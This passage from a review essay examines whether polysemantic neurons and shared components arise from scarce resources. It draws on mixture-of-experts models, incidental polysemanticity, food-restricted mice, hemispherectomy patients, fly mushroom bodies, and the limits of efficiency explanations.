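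The comparison may favour the experts for two reasons. For every concept, Herbst and colleagues searched all layers and all experts for the best one, and a model with many experts gives such a search more candidates. They also tested each expert only on the words that the router had sent to it. If the router sends an expert mostly computer code, a neuron there can look specialised for closing brackets because the expert never receives the other inputs that would activate it. This still reduces interference, since the neuron is never needed for two things at once, but the specialisation comes partly from the router rather than from the neuron itself. The study also compared finished models from different developers, which differ in more than their share of active experts.

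Herbst and colleagues could describe most of the experts they examined as specialists in some narrow task, but Ye, Yuan and Sharkey (2026), in *Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths*, found that single experts in six models handle unrelated material. They found that only the *path*, the sequence of experts that a word passes through from layer to layer, is specialised. In one model, a colon took different paths depending on whether it introduced a list, separated hours from minutes or marked a type in computer code. In another, words for "overseas" in English and Chinese followed the same path through the middle layers.

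This looks more like neural reuse than superposition. Anderson found that different tasks use many of the same brain regions in different combinations, and here different meanings use many of the same experts in different sequences. A network might work this way because a few hundred shared experts can provide far more specialised paths than there could be specialised experts. In the model with the "overseas" path, each layer has 32 experts and the path covers nine layers, so there are 32⁹, or about 35 trillion, possible paths. Running only some of the experts may therefore reduce sharing among neurons while leaving plenty of sharing among larger parts.

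### Mice on short rations

*Neocortex saves energy by reducing coding precision during food scarcity* (Padamsey, Katsanevaki and colleagues, 2022) describes the closest thing to an experiment that varies the resource in a mammal's cortex. The researchers restricted the food of adult male mice for two to three weeks, until the mice weighed 15% less than normal. Before each recording, the mice could eat until they were full, so the results reflect long-term restriction and not same-day hunger. The researchers then recorded from neurons in the primary visual cortex while the mice watched films of natural scenes or moving stripes.

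Excitatory synaptic currents were 29% smaller in the restricted mice, and reversing them took 29% less energy. In Howarth and colleagues' energy budget, such currents take half of signalling energy, so this would save about 15% of it. The neurons still fired as often as before because two other changes made up for the weaker input. The neurons' electrical resistance rose by 22%, so a given current changed their voltage more, and their resting voltage moved 6 to 7 millivolts closer to the firing threshold.

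However, the neurons became less precise. Many cells in the visual cortex respond best to lines at a particular angle, and in the restricted mice the range of angles that made a cell fire was 32% broader. The average voltage response was as sharply tuned as before, but the voltage varied more from trial to trial and started nearer the firing threshold, so lines away from a cell's preferred angle triggered spikes more often. The mice were also worse at telling similar patterns apart.

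Each neuron now responds to more stimuli without being shared among more variables. A cell that used to respond to nearly vertical lines and now also responds to lines tilted a little further still encodes one variable, the angle, but less well. Reuse would mean that the cell also represented a second variable, such as a sound or a reward, and there is no evidence of that in the experiment. In terms of the toy models, the restricted mice resemble a network that drops its least important features, which here are the small differences between angles.

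The experiment also varied the wrong kind of energy use. The energy needed to maintain extra neurons favours sharing, but the food-restricted mice saved energy on neural activity. Padamsey and colleagues estimate that these mice's cells used about as much energy at rest as those of well-fed mice. An adult mouse could hardly save much maintenance energy in three weeks anyway, since it would have to lose neurons or shrink them.

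The cortex may not have been short of energy. Food-restricted mice had less leptin, a hormone that fat cells release, and when the researchers supplied leptin, tuning became sharp again. Leptin contains no useful amount of energy, so the cortex seems to reduce its energy use in response to a signal about the body's reserves, before it runs out.

The follow-up study supports this reading. In *Sex-specific resilience of neocortex to food restriction*, Padamsey, Katsanevaki and colleagues (2024) put female mice through the same weight loss as males, which required cutting the females' food by 39%, compared with 27% for males. The females' leptin still fell by only 28%, compared with 72% for males.

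| Change under food restriction | Males | Females |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Leptin in the blood | −72% | −28% (not significant) |
| Energy use in visual cortex | −24% | −12% (not significant) |
| Selectivity for orientation | −27% | −13% (not significant) |

The researchers measured energy use by blocking ATP production and timing how fast a fluorescent signal of ATP levels faded. The 24% is how much longer the signal took to fall by half. If it faded at a constant rate, energy use fell by about 19%. In darkness, food restriction made no difference to energy use in either sex, which again suggests that the mice saved energy on neural activity and not on upkeep.

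Padamsey and colleagues conclude that the female cortex is more resilient, though they accept that their study may have missed a smaller effect in females. But both effects in females were in the same direction as in males and about half as large. Based on the published statistics, the difference between the sexes is about one standard error for energy use and 1.3 for orientation selectivity, so it could easily be due to chance. The male results come from the earlier study's data, so they are not an independent replication.

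### Animals with few neurons

A small nervous system is a better analogue of a narrow layer than the nervous system of a hungry animal. In *Reuse of identified neurons in multiple neural circuits* (2010), a commentary on Anderson's theory, Jeremy Niven and Lars Chittka suggest that animals with few neurons should reuse them more. One of their examples is the stomatogastric ganglion of crabs and lobsters, a cluster of about 30 neurons that controls the stomach muscles. It produces a slow rhythm for chewing food and a faster one for filtering it, and some of its neurons can switch from one rhythm to the other.

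This is reuse in single, identified cells, which brain scans can't show. It is weaker evidence about scarcity, because Niven and Chittka argue from examples and don't count functions per neuron across species. A crab also has many thousands of neurons elsewhere, so a shortage in the whole animal can't explain why its stomach has 30. Chewing and filtering have a lot in common, and neurons may switch between them simply because that is a good way to coordinate one stomach.

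A proper comparison across species would be hard because animals with more neurons also do more with them, so the ratio of functions to neurons could stay the same from worm to human, or even rise. It would help to compare closely related species that have similar habits but different numbers of neurons, and to count the variables that matching cells carry. Human brains at least suggest that having many neurons doesn't end reuse, although Anderson's evidence concerns regions, not single neurons.

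### People with one hemisphere

Surgeons sometimes remove or disconnect one hemisphere of a child's brain to stop severe epilepsy. The remaining hemisphere then has to support functions that are normally divided between the two. In most adults, for example, the left hemisphere contributes more to recognising words and the right contributes more to recognising faces.

Granovetter, Robert and colleagues (2022), in *With childhood hemispherectomy, one hemisphere can support—but is suboptimal for—word and face recognition*, tested people who had had a hemispherectomy in childhood. On average, they answered more than 80% of questions correctly for both words and faces, and it made no difference which hemisphere they had left, but they were less accurate on both tasks than people with two hemispheres. The researchers suggest that words and faces compete for space in the remaining hemisphere, which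 they call neural crowding.

This is roughly what we would expect from a halved layer, since both functions survive and both get a little worse. But the study measured performance, which doesn't show whether the functions share neurons. The same neurons might handle both words and faces, with occasional confusion between them, or each function might have its own patch of cortex, smaller than usual. Either could produce the same scores. Years of epilepsy and the drugs used to treat it could also lower the scores without any crowding.

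Kliemann, Adolphs and colleagues (2019), in *Intrinsic Functional Connectivity of the Brain in Adults with a Single Cerebral Hemisphere*, scanned six people whose childhood surgery had left them with one hemisphere. Activity within each network, such as those for vision or attention, was as strongly correlated as in other people, but activity in different networks was more strongly correlated than usual. The networks therefore seem to have stayed recognisable but become less independent. The scans measure blood flow, and correlated blood flow doesn't show that networks share neurons. Six people are also too few to show much about how patients vary.

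### What would match a change of width?

The biological equivalent of changing an artificial network's width would be to change the number of neurons in one brain area before they wire up, keep the area's inputs and the animal's tasks the same, and then count the variables each neuron encodes. Removing a hemisphere comes close, but it also removes inputs, including those for half of the visual field.

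In *Input density tunes Kenyon cell sensory responses in the Drosophila mushroom body*, Ahmed, Rajagopalan and colleagues (2023) used chemical and genetic methods to raise fruit flies with fewer or more Kenyon cells than usual. Each mushroom body normally has roughly 2,000 of these neurons, which receive signals from about 50 smell channels. In other flies, the researchers changed how many inputs each cell received.

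The number of inputs per cell affected how selective each cell was, but the number of cells had no clear effect. When cells received more inputs, their responses to different smells overlapped more, and the flies became worse at telling smells apart. Flies with fewer cells could still make simple discriminations, and flies with extra cells did better than normal. Similarly, Kong and colleagues found that extra neurons in artificial networks reduced interference mainly if each received fewer inputs.

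The mushroom body result counts against the idea that fewer neurons always means more sharing, but it is a poor test of scarcity, because even with half its usual cells, a fly would have about 20 for every smell channel. In the toy models, too, removing dimensions from a layer that has more than enough doesn't force any features to overlap. To settle the question, an experiment would have to reduce the number of neurons in an area that already has fewer neurons than variables to represent, and no one seems to have done this.

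## What else produces shared components?

The first network that Kong and colleagues trained had enough neurons for every clause but still mixed half of the clauses together, so a shortage of neurons can't be the only cause of sharing. Other mechanisms can also produce shared components, and most of them work even in a system with spare capacity.

### Features that land on the same neuron by chance

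Lecomte, Thaman and colleagues (2024) showed in *What Causes Polysemanticity?* that a network's random starting weights can be enough to make its neurons polysemantic. They call this *incidental polysemanticity* and present it as a second cause that can operate alongside a shortage of neurons.

Their longer report, *Incidental polysemanticity*, explains the mechanism. Its model is close to the toy model of superposition, with *n* features and *m* neurons, but it has at least as many neurons as features. Each input contains exactly one active feature, and training penalises the sum of absolute activations with strength *λ*.

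Let *W*ᵢₖ be the weight that connects feature *i* to neuron *k*, and let |*W*ᵢ| be the length of the feature's whole list of weights. Leaving aside interference and constant factors, the size of each weight changes at the rate

(1 − |*W*ᵢ|²) |*W*ᵢₖ| − *λ*

The first term increases each weight in proportion to its size, because larger weights help rebuild the feature. The second term, which comes from the penalty, shrinks every weight by the same amount. Large weights therefore grow while small ones disappear. As |*W*ᵢ| approaches 1, the growth slows and larger weights start to shrink as well, until only one is left. The feature usually ends up on the neuron where its starting weight happened to be largest.

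Two features start with their largest weights on the same neuron with probability 1/*m*. If the two weights have the same sign, the features interfere, and at least one of them loses its place on that neuron. If the signs are opposite, the ReLU removes the interference, so both features can stay. There are about *n*²/2 pairs of features, and each pair ends up sharing a neuron with probability about 1/(2*m*), so the expected number of shared neurons is about *n*²/(4*m*).

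For 256 features, the formula gives 64 shared neurons in a layer of 256 and four in a layer of 4,096. The trained networks followed it fairly closely. A layer would need more than 16,000 neurons for the expected number of shared neurons to fall below one.

Each pair of features that shares a neuron looks just like an opposite pair in the toy model of superposition, so it may not be possible to tell from the finished network whether chance or a shortage of neurons produced it. One test is to widen the layer. If a shortage of neurons were the only cause, sharing should stop once each feature could have its own neuron, whereas the number of chance collisions only halves each time the width doubles. Another test is to retrain from new random weights. Chance would then pair different features, but a network with too few neurons should keep pairing features that rarely occur together.

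The set-up makes sharing unusually easy because its features are never active together, so they can share a neuron without hurting performance. In the discussion published with the report, one reader predicted that incidental polysemanticity would drop sharply, perhaps to zero, if features sometimes occurred together. An author agreed that the assumption matters but thought it was fairly realistic for unrelated features.

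Training might also leave features on the same neuron when sharing does a little harm. To move to an unused neuron, a feature would have to split its weight between the old neuron and the new one for a while. Splitting a direction of length 1 evenly between two neurons raises the sum of its absolute weights from 1 to 1.41, so a penalty on that sum makes the move less likely. Few modern networks use this penalty, however, and the report does not establish how much of the polysemanticity in real networks is incidental.

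Chance can also mix variables in models of the brain. *Reservoir Computing Properties of Neural Dynamics in Prefrontal Cortex* describes a reservoir, a network whose internal connections are random and fixed. In its simulations, 99.9% of 1,000 neurons had mixed selectivity, although the connections had not been trained to combine variables. In *Hebbian-inspired rewiring of a random network replicates pattern of selectivity* (2014), Lindsay, Rigotti and colleagues analysed recordings of prefrontal neurons in monkeys and found that simple models with random inputs only partly explained the mixing. The match improved when they rewired the random network with a rule based on Hebbian learning, which strengthens connections between neurons that are active together.

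### More ways to overlap than to stay apart

*Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation* (Adler, Alistarh and Shavit, 2025) describes a network with 16 hidden neurons trained on a formula with eight clauses, each of which is true when two specific inputs are both on. Each clause could have had its own neuron, with eight left over, but the network used six neurons for one clause, five for another and four for a third, and a single neuron responded to four different clauses.

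The network still works because the overlaps are small. For example, two inputs from the same clause activate the same six neurons, while two inputs from different clauses share only two. Other neurons, with negative output weights, help cancel the remaining false signal.

Adler and colleagues suggest, but haven't tested, that training finds such solutions because there are so many of them. By a rough count, there are about 500 million ways to give each of eight clauses its own neuron out of 16. If each clause can instead use any four neurons, there are 1,820 choices for each clause and about 10²⁶ for all eight. Many of these would overlap too much to work, and having more solutions doesn't guarantee that training is more likely to reach them.

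One test would be to start training with a separate neuron for each clause, which requires a layer with at least as many neurons as clauses. If the network kept this arrangement and performed as well as one trained ordinarily, the overlap in ordinary training would be due to overlapping solutions being easier to find. If it moved to an overlapping arrangement with a lower loss, sharing would have some benefit of its own.

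The choice of activation function can also affect whether components are shared. *Coding schemes in neural networks learning classification tasks* (van Meegen and Sompolinsky, 2024) examines which classes activate each neuron in wide networks that sort inputs into a few classes. The analysis covers all the sets of weights that fit the training data, favoring sets with small weights.

| Activation function | Typical solution |
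| --- | --- |
| Linear | Every neuron responds to all classes, with different strengths |
| Sigmoidal (output levels off at 0 and 1) | Large groups of neurons have the same on-or-off pattern, such as 1-1-0: active for the first two classes but not for the third |
| ReLU | Only a few neurons respond to the classes |

These networks had hundreds of neurons for two or three classes, so neurons were not scarce. The overall similarity between the responses to different inputs was much the same with all three activation functions, so an experimenter who measured only that similarity could miss the difference in how the classes are distributed across individual neurons.

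A neuron with the pattern 1-1-0 may not be polysemantic in any interesting sense, since it could be a specialised detector for "not the third class". But the result shows that the number of classes per neuron can change while the width and task stay the same.

### Old circuits are easier to find

Anderson's theory of neural reuse doesn't depend on scarce energy either. Evolution may favour old circuits because they are easier to find than new ones. Anderson opens his paper with a passage from Darwin (1862), who imagines someone building a machine for a new purpose out of old wheels, springs and pulleys.

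Natural selection can only keep changes that occur, and several useful changes rarely occur at once. Anderson points out that an old circuit may need little more than a connection to another circuit to gain a new use. Suppose that this connection requires one mutation, while a new circuit requires three and is useless until it has all of them. If each mutation occurs independently in one birth in 10,000, all three occur together in only one birth in a trillion. Evolution would then reuse the old circuit even if neurons and energy were unlimited.

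These numbers are invented, and the gap would be much smaller if the intermediate steps were useful or could spread by chance. Duplication is a bigger problem for the argument. Evolution often copies genes and then changes one of the copies, and it may be able to do something similar with circuits. If copying is easy, limited search can explain why a new function starts in an old circuit, but not why it stays there. Two copies would avoid interference, so some disadvantage must outweigh that benefit, and the upkeep of a second circuit is an obvious candidate.

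A similar test is possible in artificial networks. *Incidental polysemanticity* proposes copying a shared neuron, halving the outgoing weights of both copies, adding a little noise to their inputs and training further. If each copy came to represent one feature, the original sharing would have been an accident of training. It is unclear from the paper whether anyone has tried this.

In brains, limited search and scarce energy predict different patterns. If search is the limit, which functions share a circuit should depend on evolutionary history. Evolutionarily older regions should have more uses. Anderson's finding that regions further back in the brain have more uses fits this, if those regions are older. Two species whose neurons use the same amount of energy could also reuse different circuits because their ancestors had different ones. If energy is the limit, sharing should depend on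 how much energy neurons use now, and two functions that interfere should separate when neurons need less.

Learning may reuse old circuits for the same reason. Anderson compares his theory with Dehaene's neuronal recycling, in which people learn a skill such as reading by repurposing circuits that evolved for something else.

Evolution and gradient descent, the usual method of training networks, both improve an existing system in small steps, so limited search could be a common cause of sharing. But the resemblance is fairly loose, because gradient descent normally starts from random weights rather than working circuits, and it calculates a useful direction of change for every weight at once.

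### Tasks that need the same operation

A component can also serve several tasks because they all include the same step. For example, an animal may have to remember a direction for a few seconds before looking towards it, looking away from it or comparing it with another, and one memory circuit can support all three tasks.

In *Task representations in neural networks trained to perform many cognitive tasks*, Yang and colleagues (2019) trained one recurrent network on 20 cognitive tasks. Many units formed clusters that specialised in particular processes. The network could also perform some tasks when given a combination of the instructions for others. For instance, it could respond in the opposite direction after a delay when given the instruction for an immediate opposite response, plus the instruction for a delayed ordinary response, minus the instruction for an immediate ordinary response.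 This works only if the network represents "wait" and "reverse" similarly across tasks.

Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo (2024), in *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs*, looked for the shared steps in the network's activity over time and found recurring patterns, or *motifs*, that each carried out one operation. All the tasks that required remembering a direction used the same ring attractor, a circle of stable activity patterns with one for each direction. In networks restricted to positive activations, clusters of units implemented the motifs, and removing a cluster impaired the tasks that relied on it. After an initial phase of learning, the networks learned new tasks quickly by reconfiguring existing motifs.

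In Anderson's terms, a motif has one working (the operation it performs) and many uses (the tasks it serves). Unrelated features packed into a narrow layer need not share an operation, so they should be able to separate if the layer is made wider. Extra neurons give two tasks that need the same operation no similar reason to separate, unless the system has to perform both at the same time.

Neither group of researchers set out to test whether old circuits limit the form new ones can take, but results from Yang and colleagues fit that idea. When their network learned its tasks one after another, with a method that protects connections important for earlier tasks, its units became more mixed and more like recorded prefrontal neurons. The number of units doesn't explain this change.

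The closest human equivalent to removing a cluster is a brain injury. The psychologist Max Coltheart has defended the assumption that each function has its own region, which would explain why some injuries impair one ability and leave others intact. Anderson replies that local damage can have such specific effects even in systems without separate modules. He adds that specific deficits are the exception, and that even patients famous for one often have several other problems. Injuries are therefore compatible with shared operations, but they are weaker evidence than removing a known motif from a network, because an injury may damage several neighbouring circuits at once.

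Related inputs can also make a neuron look more mixed than it is. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) points out that a neuron may seem to respond to several concepts because they share a word. A neuron active for river banks and savings banks could simply be detecting "bank". Measures that count concepts would score it as polysemantic even though it detects only one word. Shi and colleagues cite a more basic problem. Bolukbasi and colleagues (2021) found that random directions in a language model produced coherent-looking groups of examples about as often as trained neurons did. Some lists of what a neuron "responds to" may therefore reveal little about how the network divides its work.

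### Mixing that makes readout more flexible

Mixed selectivity can be useful even when neurons are plentiful, because it lets a simple readout respond to combinations of variables. Suppose an animal should press a lever if a light is red and a tone is high, or if the light is green and the tone is low. One specialised neuron fires for a red light and another for a high tone. A third, mixed neuron fires only when the light is red and the tone is high.

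| Light and tone | Red neuron | High-tone neuron | Mixed neuron | Press? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Red, high | 1 | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| Red, low | 1 | 0 | 0 | No |
| Green, high | 0 | 1 | 0 | No |
| Green, low | 0 | 0 | 0 | Yes |

No weighted sum of the two specialised neurons can solve this task. If their weights are *u* and *v*, the sums are *u* + *v* and 0 for the two "yes" rows, and *u* and *v* for the two "no" rows. Both pairs have the same total, so the "yes" sums can't both be above a threshold while the "no" sums are both below it. Adding the mixed neuron lets the readout solve the task by giving each specialised neuron a weight of −1 and the mixed neuron a weight of 2. The sum is then 0 in both "yes" rows and −1 in both "no" rows.

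The mixing has to be nonlinear, because a neuron whose firing rate was the sum of the other two neurons' rates would add nothing that the readout couldn't already calculate.

Rigotti and colleagues (2013), in *The importance of mixed selectivity in complex cognitive tasks*, looked for this advantage in recordings from the prefrontal cortex of monkeys. The monkeys had to remember a sequence of two images and were then tested in one of two ways, which gave 24 combinations of sequence and test. The researchers estimated the dimension of the population's activity across these combinations. At the maximum dimension, a linear readout can divide the combinations into two groups in any of the 2²⁴ (nearly 17 million) possible ways.

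The estimated dimension reached the maximum and was higher than in a simulated population of equally noisy specialised neurons. It fell on trials when the monkeys made mistakes, even though the activity still carried information about which images they had seen. This is good evidence that the combinations matter for behaviour, though it is a correlation. Shi and colleagues note that the estimate reached its maximum only after the researchers enlarged the recorded population by resampling it.

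Mixing of this kind seems to vary across the cortex. *More Prominent Nonlinear Mixed Selectivity in the Dorsolateral Prefrontal than Posterior Parietal* (Dang, Li and colleagues, 2022) reports that monkeys had more neurons with nonlinear mixed selectivity in part of the prefrontal cortex than in the parietal cortex, because more prefrontal cells became selective as a trial went on. The prefrontal cortex may need more of these neurons to support a wider range of rules, but the comparison doesn't show why the areas differ.

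Extra neurons should increase nonlinear mixing if it serves flexible readout, but reduce it if it comes from a shortage of neurons. The lever task used three neurons for two variables, and a larger population can represent more combinations. In superposition, extra neurons let features separate. An experimenter could test these predictions by comparing areas or animals that have different numbers of neurons for the same variables. If those with more neurons had more nonlinear mixing, scarcity would be a poor explanation of it.

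Mixing can also make the original variables harder to recover. In *Neural population coding of multiple stimuli*, Orhan and Ma (2015) studied neurons whose responses to two stimuli are averages of their responses to each one. A version with only two neurons shows the problem. Let the first neuron's rate be (1 − *a*)*s*₁ + *as*₂ and the second's be *as*₁ + (1 − *a*)*s*₂, each with independent noise of the same size. To recover *s*₁ without bias, a readout must undo the mixing, which multiplies the variance of the noise by

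((1 − *a*)² + *a*²) / (1 − 2*a*)²

With no mixing, this factor is 1. It rises to 1.9 when *a* is 0.2 and to 13 when *a* is 0.4. At 0.5 both neurons carry the same average, so no readout can separate the stimuli. In Orhan and Ma's numerical comparisons, which Shi and colleagues review, mixing did more damage than halving the neurons' response strength or doubling their variability relative to the mean.

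Johnston (2020) reports that populations with nonlinear mixed selectivity made many fewer decoding errors than specialised ones, even with the same number of spikes. This looks like the opposite result, but the two studies use different kinds of mixing. Suppose two variables can each take ten values. A specialised code has 20 neurons, and each combination makes two of them fire one spike each. A fully mixed code has 100 neurons, one for each combination, and the active neuron fires two spikes. Combinations that differ in only one variable share an active neuron in the specialised code, but no two combinations share one in the mixed code. The closest activity patterns are also twice as far apart in the mixed code, so noise is less likely to turn one pattern into another.

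The mixed code needs five times as many neurons, so a shortage of neurons would count against it. But it is more reliable for the same number of spikes, which could be an advantage when spikes are limited. Flexible readout therefore works without scarcity, but reliability may still give an animal an energy-related reason to mix variables. This reason is separate from the baseline energy use that determines whether neurons are mixed or specialised in the theory of Dorrell and colleagues.

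### Can an efficiency explanation be wrong?

Saving energy could explain a brain with a few busy neurons, if maintaining neurons uses a lot of energy, or one with many quiet neurons, if firing does. Saving wiring could explain both compact clusters and hubs with long connections. Because each explanation fits such different outcomes, we learn little from it about why a particular one occurred.

In *The Spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian Paradigm* (1979), Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin accused evolutionary biologists of treating every trait as if natural selection had designed it. When one story about a trait's purpose failed, they wrote, biologists tended to replace it with another, or to call the trait the best compromise between competing demands. Spandrels are the tapering spaces between the arches that support a dome. They are a by-product of putting a dome on arches,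 but the mosaics in St Mark's Basilica in Venice fit them so well that a visitor might think the architect designed the arches around them.

Shared neurons could be spandrels in this sense. The pairs in Lecomte and colleagues' model serve no purpose, but someone who saw only the finished network could easily describe them as an efficient use of space.

Levy and Baxter's rule for efficient codes shows how easy it is to fit a cost afterwards. With *p* as the active fraction and *r* as the cost of an active neuron relative to a silent one, it can be rewritten as

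*r* = log *p* / log(1 − *p*)

| Observed active fraction | Cost ratio that would make it optimal |
| --- | --- |
| 1% | 458 |
| 3% | 115 |
| 10% | 22 |
| 20% | 7 |
| 40% | 1.8 |

Any active fraction up to a half is the most efficient for some value of *r*, so a researcher who estimates *r* from the observed fraction will always find that the code is optimal. The rule for when brain functions share a circuit has the same weakness, because someone could assume that collisions would cause a small loss whenever two functions share a circuit and a large loss whenever they don't.

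The biologist John Maynard Smith gave the standard reply in *Optimization Theory in Evolution* (1978). He argued that researchers using an optimality model assume, rather than test, that nature optimises. They test a particular claim about what an animal gains, what it loses and which options it has. If the prediction fails, at least one part of that claim is wrong.

This reply works only if the corrected model can fail too. Cherniak's group attributed the better layouts for the cat's cortex to the areas they had left out. That explanation can be tested, although it sounds like the kind of rescue Gould and Lewontin had in mind. If it is right, better layouts should become rarer as researchers add the missing areas, as happened with the roundworm.

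The philosopher Mazviita Chirimuuta (2014), in *Minimal models and canonical neural computations*, defends efficiency explanations on different grounds. Chirimuuta argues that *efficient coding explanations* are closer to optimality explanations in biology than to descriptions of mechanisms, which many neuroscientists and philosophers think are what explain a neuron's behavior. They explain why a system performs a computation by showing what makes it a good way to handle information, and quite different physical mechanisms can carry out the same computation.

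If Chirimuuta is right, one efficiency explanation could cover both a brain and an artificial network, although they have almost no machinery in common. But leaving out the mechanism also removes one way of finding mistakes. Recordings from a neuron can't show that an assumed resource limit is wrong unless someone has said how that limit would appear in the neuron. Her argument justifies efficiency explanations in general, but each one still needs independent evidence for the resource limits it assumes.

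The objection is weaker for artificial networks, because researchers specify the loss and width before training. But they can still overlook influences on sharing other than a shortage of width, such as weight decay, the starting weights and the activation function.

### What to fix before looking at the result

A claim that sharing is efficient can be tested if it specifies five things in advance:

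1. **The resource and its unit.** "The brain is economical" can refer to spikes, membrane, wire or volume, and these often favour different designs.
2. **The size of each cost, from separate evidence.** Attwell and Laughlin calculated the energy used by spikes and resting potentials from the movement of ions. They didn't infer it from how sparse cortical activity is, so their figures can contradict the predicted code.
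3. **The alternatives.** Sharing may be better than dropping a function but worse than copying a circuit. A comparison that leaves out copying can't show that sharing is best.
4. **The performance that every alternative must reach.** The food-restricted mice saved energy at the expense of precision. Without a fixed standard of precision, almost any saving could count as efficient.
5. **A result that would count against the claim.** This includes how far a system can be from the optimum before the model has failed.

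Dorrell and colleagues' range condition meets these standards well, because nobody can explain away a failed prediction by changing the strength of the energy penalty. Its assumption about how energy use grows with firing rate still needs separate evidence.

If scarcity explains polysemantic neurons, a layer with 256 features should have no shared neurons once it has 256 neurons. Lecomte and colleagues found shared neurons in networks up to 16 times that wide, so a shortage of neurons did not cause the sharing in their model.
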